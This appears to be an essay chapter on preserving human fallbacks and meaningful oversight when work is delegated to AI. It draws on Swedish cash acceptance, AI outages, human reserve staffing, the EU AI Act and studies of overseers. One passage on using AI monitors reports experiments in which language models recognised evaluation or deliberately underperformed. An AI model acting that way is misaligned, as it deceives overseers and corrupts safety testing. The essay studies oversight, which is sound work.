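Swedish shops were largely free to refuse cash, because the law lets a buyer and seller agree on how to pay. Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2017), in *Cashless Society*, modelled when a shop would do so. Let c be the fixed yearly cost of accepting cash, x the profit margin on sales before payment costs, and v the cost of handling each krona received in cash. Accepting cash is worthwhile as long as yearly cash sales are at least

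r* = c / (x − v)

Suppose a café pays 30,000 kronor a year for a safe and cash collection, has a 20% margin and spends 5% of its cash takings on handling. It should accept cash if its cash sales are at least 30,000 / 0.15, or 200,000 kronor. If its total sales are 4 million kronor, cash has to make up at least 5% of them.

This calculation assumes that the café loses every cash sale if it stops taking cash. If half of those customers would pay by card instead, and the café would make the same profit on them, it would lose half as much by refusing cash, so the threshold would double to 10% of sales. A shop can therefore have good reason to drop cash because its customers have started carrying cards, even if they still pay in cash as often as before.

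Each refusal then gives customers another reason to carry a card instead of cash, which pushes more shops below their thresholds. As cash use falls, banks also have less reason to provide places to deposit cash. In the Riksbank's survey of small businesses, security was the main reason for giving up cash, followed by the time it takes and the difficulty of depositing the day's takings. All of this can happen without conformity. Many people also find cards and phones more convenient, so the fall in cash use doesn't show how strong the feedback was.

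### The day cash was supposed to end

In 2017, Jonas Hedman and Niklas Arvidsson forecast when Swedish shops would stop accepting cash. According to the Marshall Society, a student economics society at Cambridge, they predicted that refusing cash would become rational for the average merchant on 24 March 2023. Hedman put the threshold at cash making up 7% of payments. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that 97% of retailers took cash at the time and about half expected to stop by 2025.

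Cash acceptance had not collapsed when the date passed. Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024* (2024) reports that almost nine in ten members of the Swedish Trade Federation still accepted cash, though its membership did not include restaurants, hairdressers or many pharmacies. In a broader survey, 71% of businesses accepted cash, according to Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025). A year later, the figure for small businesses was 67%.

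The forecasters nevertheless concluded that they had been right. *Old Soldiers Never Die* (Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf, 2025) defines a society as cash-free when cash is no longer "a generally accepted medium of exchange", and says that Sweden reached this point on 24 March 2023. A third of small businesses refusing cash is a big change from 3% of retailers, but the other two-thirds still take it, so this definition is little use for deciding whether cash still works as a fallback.

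Businesses that still accept cash estimate that it makes up 7% of their customers' payments. That is the threshold in Hedman's model, so many of them are probably below it and accept cash anyway. One possible reason is that cash lets a shop stay open when its card terminal fails, a benefit the model omits because it counts only the profit on ordinary cash sales. Small businesses named cash and the mobile payment service Swish as their most common backups for a lost internet connection.

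### What the Swedish state did to keep cash usable

Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies in Sweden have had to accept cash at staffed checkouts. The Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved* says banks must also offer consumers places to deposit cash, and offer businesses services for getting change and depositing their takings. The law, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026), exempts a shop if handling cash would leave it unable to keep its premises secure or afford to stay open.

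The law came while most of the system still existed, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Swedes more worried about a crisis. The share of people who disliked the decline of cash rose from 36% in 2022 to almost half in 2025. The central bank has opened two more cash distribution offices, and in March 2026 it advised the public to keep several ways to pay (Riksbank, *New recommendations for public payment preparedness*, 2026). But shops and banks have to pay much of the cost of the new duties.

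A failure in 2025 had already shown how weak the backup was. Bankomat, which runs cash machines for the banks, took over its own cash deliveries from another company. Between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were out of service at times. Riksbank analysts point out that the banks still met their legal duty to have a place to withdraw cash within 25 kilometres of 99.7% of the population.

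The banks met the rule partly because it counts ICA supermarkets, which made up 41% of withdrawal points at the end of the year. Only customers of two banks can withdraw cash there, and only if the shop has enough in the till. The rule also has no capacity requirement, so the banks could remove 838 cash machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply, although the remaining ones could hardly serve everyone in an emergency. Likewise, a hospital that required "a qualified radiologist on site" as its fallback for AI could meet the requirement with one radiologist, even if there were a thousand scans to read.

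### When people lost access to AI

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, four months after its release. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect on the work of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian programmers produced about 50% less in the first two working days of the block, compared with programmers elsewhere in Europe, and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet restrictions rose, so some of them probably recovered by continuing to use ChatGPT.

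The size of this effect is doubtful. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. We can't learn much about fallback skill from either result, because few people would have forgotten how to program after four months.

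Outages show what people do when they lose access to AI for a few hours. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded fewer shares during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. Some investors seem to have delayed or skipped trades instead of analysing the news themselves or switching to another AI. The customer-service agents described earlier kept working during outages, and they worked faster than they had before they were given AI.

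In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Customers could still use weaker models or those of other companies, so the withdrawal mainly tested how easily they could switch. To find out whether any went back to working without AI, researchers would need to compare customers' spending on other models with how much work they completed.

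For many organisations, a second AI supplier is the cheapest fallback. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for less than an hour a year. If a fifth of each supplier's downtime comes from something they share, such as a cloud provider, both are down at once for about 18 hours a year. Having a second supplier also makes it easier to resist a price rise. But a second supplier doesn't help if a government restricts both suppliers or both models make the same mistakes, and it gives people no practice at the task.

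### Why some fallbacks came back

The four older cases differ in how much capacity was left when people wanted it again:

| Fallback | What remained in 2026 | Who pays to keep it | When the problem came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, United States | No national service | Nobody | Interference spread after the shutdown |
| Radio beacons, United States | About 76% of beacons in April | The government, and pilots for their receivers | The FAA planned for GPS failures before closing beacons |
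| Celestial navigation, US Navy | Regular training, after a gap | The Navy | Worry about cyberattacks grew after training stopped |
| Cash, Sweden | 67% of small businesses accept it | Shops, banks and the state | Cash machines failed while most shops still took cash |

The number of people who have to act together seems to matter a great deal, though four cases can't establish a rule. The Navy could restore celestial navigation by training its own sailors. Restoring Loran requires a government to build transmitters and thousands of users to buy receivers, each of whom benefits only if the others do their part. Swedes who want to use cash depend on shops, banks and delivery companies to handle it.

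People delegate both kinds of task to AI. A translator who can still translate needs little more than a computer and a client willing to wait, but a hospital needs many radiologists working at once.

Money also affects whether a backup is kept. Closing Loran-C saved the government $36 million a year, which showed in the budget straight away, while the harm from having no backup was uncertain and would fall on other people. The FAA kept more beacons partly because that harm would have fallen on pilots, who had an association to speak for them, as future patients of a radiology department do not.

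### How large a human reserve needs to be

Suppose an AI system helps a department process 1,000 cases a day. A worker without AI can process 20 a day, so replacing the AI completely would take 50 people. If one case in ten is urgent, five people could handle the urgent ones.

Those five people have to know which cases are urgent, and the AI may have been doing that sorting. If a person needs one minute to sort each case, 1,000 cases take almost 17 hours, or about a day's work for two more people. The department therefore needs seven people on duty. If it runs every day of the year and each person works 220 days, it needs 12 people in the reserve (7 × 365 / 220).

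Regular staff can serve as the reserve. Suppose a worker with AI can do 100 cases a day. The department then needs ten people on duty and 17 on its payroll, and 12 of those 17 can form the reserve. Keeping 50 people on duty would require a payroll of 83, and few managers would pay for 66 more people than normal work requires.

The reserve also needs practice. If each of its 12 members works without AI one day in ten, together they spend 264 days a year doing so. On each of those days, a person completes 20 cases instead of 100, so the department falls behind by 80. That is 21,120 cases a year, which would take a worker with AI about 211 days. Keeping the reserve in practice therefore costs a department of 17 about one extra salary.

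One day in ten is a guess, and practising one day in five would cost about two salaries. Regular tests without AI would show how much practice the reserve needs. The department should also make sure the reserve can open the files, use the old software and sign off the work when the supplier's system is down.

A reserve of this size is only a stopgap. It leaves 900 cases a day undone, so a ten-day outage creates a backlog of 9,000. If the department can manage 1,100 cases a day with overtime once the AI is back, clearing the backlog takes 90 days. For a longer failure, it would need a second supplier to take over most of the work while its own people handled the urgent cases. To give up AI for good, the department would have to increase the number of people on duty from seven to 50, and the 12 people in the reserve would have to train the new staff.

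## What human control requires of the people in charge

A hospital with a trained reserve still needs somebody to notice when the AI goes wrong and decide to switch it off. Laws and company policies usually give this job to a human overseer. An overseer's ability to do the job depends partly on whether it requires the skill that the AI has replaced.

### An idea from the debate on weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Critics argue that these weapons can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers, that no machine should decide who lives or dies, and that a court might have nobody it could fairly blame for a war crime. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that humans must remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them.

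The term "meaningful human control" includes the word "meaningful" because an operator can be present without controlling anything. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that it is common in automated warfare simply to require an operator "in the kill chain". That operator may have little information, little time and a display that favours one answer.

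Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The latest talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations. The 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, and Russia did (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). No treaty yet sets out what an operator must know or be able to do.

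### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have defined meaningful human control in more detail than diplomats have. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's.

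Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this theory into two conditions for controlling a machine. *Tracking* means the machine's behaviour changes when the relevant facts or human reasons change. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An AI system for X-rays would fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise the emergency ward's scanner instead of pneumonia.

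*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the machine understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also realises that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody satisfies the tracing condition, even if everyone means well.

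Loss of skill can produce the same gap in a hospital. The supplier knows that its software misses some rib fractures and expects radiologists to catch them. The radiologist signs each report and accepts responsibility for it. But after years of barely looking at the images, the radiologist no longer knows which fractures are hard to see and assumes that the software finds them all.

Tracing requires understanding, which is not quite the same as skill. An engineer can know exactly when an autopilot will fail without being able to land a plane. A specialist at another hospital could also satisfy the tracing condition if they understood the software and accepted responsibility for its use. A radiologist's loss of skill therefore causes tracing to fail only if nobody else meets these requirements.

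Control in this sense doesn't require anyone to approve each action. A city could keep self-driving cars under control partly by giving them separate lanes, so they never meet a cyclist. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon is in control of it. Researchers have applied the two conditions to medicine, for example in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software. But the concept remains vague and contested in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*.

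### Four abilities, tested on a doctor

A person in charge of an AI system must be able to notice that something is wrong, judge particular outputs, stop the system and run the service afterwards. A hospital might have a doctor oversee software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, even though that doctor hasn't read an X-ray unaided for five years.

This doctor can still notice some failures. Suppose the software normally flags 16 of the 200 scans it reads each week, and the number drops to 6 after the hospital installs a new scanner. Anyone who sees the weekly totals can tell that something has probably changed. The doctor may also notice that patients the software cleared keep coming back with a fever. But if the software starts flagging the wrong 16 patients, the total will look normal. Noticing that kind of error requires information from outside the software, and the ability to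 read X-rays is only one source of it.

Judging the output takes more skill, especially when the software has found nothing. If it marks a patch on the lung, the doctor has to examine only that patch, and even an out-of-practice doctor may recognise an obvious pneumonia. If it clears the scan, the doctor has to search the whole image to check it, which is the same work as reading it without the software. Checking only the 16 flagged scans saves 184 readings a week but catches none of the cases the software missed. The doctor can sometimes avoid reading the image by examining the patient or ordering a CT scan, but doing this for everyone would be too expensive.

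Skill helps but doesn't guarantee good judgement. When the AI was wrong in the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists were usually wrong too, though less often than inexperienced ones.

Stopping the software takes no diagnostic skill. The doctor needs a working off switch, the authority to use it and enough confidence to face annoyed colleagues. Deciding whether to stop it is harder, because the doctor has to compare the faulty software with whatever would replace it.

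Running the service after a switch back to human work takes the full skill, because somebody must read 200 scans a week. The overseer doesn't need that skill if enough colleagues still have it, so a manager who has never read an X-ray could oversee the switch.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets oversight duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* in the European Commission's published text, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 26* in the European Commission's published text covers the organisations that use them:

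| Ability | What the two articles require |
|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | Suppliers must enable overseers to monitor the system and remain aware of automation bias |
| Judging the output | Suppliers must enable overseers to interpret it correctly |
| Stopping the system | Suppliers must enable overseers to override it or halt it "in a safe state"; users must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk |
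| Running the service afterwards | Nothing |

The Act mentions only one cognitive bias, automation bias, but making overseers aware of it is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that training and instructions can't prevent it.

Organisations must also choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Neither article requires overseers to remain able to do the task without AI. A regulator could argue that a radiologist who can't read X-rays lacks the necessary competence, but a hospital could reply that its overseer only needs to know how the software works. Aviation rules are more specific and require airline pilots to have made a minimum number of recent take-offs and landings.

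The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device would probably come under the later date.

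The amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The technical standards meant to help suppliers comply are also late. By October 2026, only one, on quality management, had appeared. Whoever drafts the others could still recommend that overseers take regular tests without AI.

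### Oversight that exists only on paper

Requiring human oversight can do harm if nobody is able to provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without precisely defining the word.

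Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. An organisation can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each one without thinking. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London who were checking a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule software that recommends releasing defendants before trial, which increases the number detained. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the software's reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because it can make people trust wrong advice more.

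This evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a human reviewer makes a bad system safe, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. Green cites one evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overruled many of an algorithm's errors. A judge may also overrule the software for good reasons that it doesn't take into account, though such reasons would hardly explain the different treatment of Black and white defendants.

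The judges also still had the skill to decide these cases, which courts had handled for many years without software. So an overseer can keep the relevant skill and still oversee badly. Keeping radiologists in practice would make good oversight possible, but a hospital would still have to test whether they catch errors.

Green also argues that these rules make faulty systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it can, the court should have asked whether the score was accurate and fair enough, instead of relying on judges to correct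 it.

Green would make public agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would be better than assuming that oversight works, but overseers' skills can fade after approval, so an agency would need to test the oversight again every year or two.

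### Blame without power

An overseer who can't control a system may still take the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447, and how the media covered them. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where people wrongly hold the nearest human operator responsible for a failure over which that person had only limited control. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

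Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the police officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it despite public opposition.

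The detective could have prevented the arrest by investigating better, but didn't choose the software or decide how the department would use it. The officers and their leaders could reasonably share the blame. The AI Act will normally require two competent people to confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt the police.

Elish's cases show that operators can get too much of the blame, but famous accidents can't show how often this happens. Official investigators may also be fairer than the press. The French report on Air France 447 criticised the crew's actions but noted their lack of training.

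A radiologist who has lost the skill of reading X-rays, or has only four seconds for each one, is likely to become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The radiologist's signature suggests that someone checked the scan, so a patient's lawyer will start with the radiologist. To judge whether the blame is fair, the lawyer should also ask who set the four-second limit or cancelled the training.

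### Does an overseer need the skill?

Many people judge work they couldn't do themselves. A diner can tell that soup is too salty without being able to cook, and a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line even if finding it took years. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat ease of checking as one of the main differences between tasks. They expect open-ended research, for example, to need either a highly trusted system or expensive human oversight.

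Green claims that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one yourself. That may be true of predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody can look up the answer in advance, but it is false of many other tasks. For X-rays, which is harder depends on whether the software has found something. Green's objection therefore applies to some delegated work, and an employer should find out whether its own work is of that kind before paying to preserve everyone's skills.

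Even quick checks can add up. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task and AI produces ten times as much work, the overseer has twice as much to do as before. Tomašev and colleagues call for research into how many AI agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many mistakes.

Another AI system could do much of this checking. Suppose the pneumonia software misses 10 cases in every 100, and the hospital adds a second system that also misses 10 in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss one case in 100. If the second system shares half of the first one's blind spots, both will miss at least five. When the two disagree, a CT scan could show which is right, so nobody at the hospital would need to read the X-ray.

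This is a strong objection to the idea that people must personally check everything. A second system could even take over if the first one failed, but it wouldn't help if both had the same fault. The hospital would still have to find out which errors the two systems share, for instance by looking at later diagnoses. A language model used as the monitor may also be hard to test. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which such models recognised that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed.

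Returning the work to humans may also be worse for patients. Suppose the software finds 90 of every 100 pneumonias and doctors working alone find 80. After a fault, the software finds only 75. If the doctors have kept their skill, the hospital should switch it off. If they now find only 65, the hospital would miss another ten cases in every 100 by switching it off, so it should keep using the software even though its doctors used to do better.

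The objection is right that the hospital's first duty is to its patients, not to human control for its own sake. That duty is a reason to use good software, but it doesn't justify letting doctors lose the ability to work without it. Because the doctors lost skill, the software can now get much worse before it makes sense to stop using it. Whether preventing this loss of skill is worth the cost depends on how likely a serious fault is and what else the hospital could do with the money.

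A few experts might be enough to provide control for a whole country. Suppose AI reads 10 million scans a year and ten experts reread a random 1% of them, or 10,000 each. If a fault makes the AI miss disease in one scan in 2,000, the experts' sample will contain about 50 misses. Even if they catch only half, they will find 25, which is plenty to show that something is wrong.

The experts would be much worse at catching a local fault. Imagine that a new scanner at one hospital makes the AI miss disease in one scan in 100. If the hospital does 20,000 scans a year, 200 patients will get a wrong result. The experts will reread about 200 of the hospital's scans, which will contain two misses. They will probably catch one, and they might easily dismiss it as an isolated mistake.

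A few experts can find widespread faults in the AI and advise a regulator, but each hospital also needs its own checks. Ten experts can't read 10 million scans if hospitals have to stop using the AI. They will also retire, and their successors will need years of practice.

### The right to stop and the power to stop

A manager or regulator can have the legal right to switch off a system but no tolerable way to use it. Suppose ten hospitals in a region each use AI to read 1,000 scans a day. If one hospital switches off its AI and has nobody to read its scans, the other nine can each take about 111 extra scans a day, or 11% more than usual. If a regulator finds a dangerous fault in the software and orders all ten to stop using it, the region has nowhere to send its 10,000 daily scans.

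Each hospital may believe it has a fallback because its neighbours could help. That works only while most of them don't need help themselves. As more hospitals delegate the same task to the same system, each one loses some of its ability to stop using it, even if nothing changes at that hospital.

People outside the hospitals may come to depend on the AI too. If scans become quick and cheap, family doctors may order more of them, and surgeons may schedule operations expecting results the same day. A hospital that went back to its old staffing level would then have too few staff to meet the new demand.

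Authorities have stopped AI systems that people could manage without, as Italy did with ChatGPT and the US government did with two of Anthropic's models. Neither case shows what a government would do about a system that its health service couldn't replace.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem in aviation. Modern airliners have systems that can steer them away from collisions, and pilots sometimes need to override these systems. Van den Hoven argued that pilots should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't, and is then "locked-in", may be responsible for the resulting collision. If the pilot had no reasonable way to find out, the designers or inspectors may be responsible.

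By the same reasoning, a hospital board that let its fallback disappear may be responsible for harm that it can no longer prevent. That would help a patient who sues, but the hospital still couldn't read its scans. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing is also supposed to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. A board that can only take the blame afterwards doesn't meet that standard.

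The lack of a fallback can also discourage people from looking for faults. Under the AI Act, a hospital will have to suspend a high-risk system once it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A hospital that can't manage without the system therefore has an incentive not to look for such a reason. The regulator may be tempted to accept the supplier's reassurances, and a supplier that knows this has less to fear from a threat of suspension.

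Regulators and managers can respond to a fault in an AI system without switching it off everywhere. They could go back to an earlier version, suspend the software only for the new scanner, bring in a second supplier, or let the AI sort scans by urgency while people read the most urgent ones. These options need fewer skilled people than returning all the work to humans, so a regulator that prepares them in advance can act on a fault sooner.

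The regulator can hold drills to test its power to stop the AI. It could have one hospital work without the AI for a day, with extra staff ready to step in if patients were at risk. It should then repeat the drill at several hospitals at once, because a single hospital may succeed only because its neighbours still have their AI switched on.
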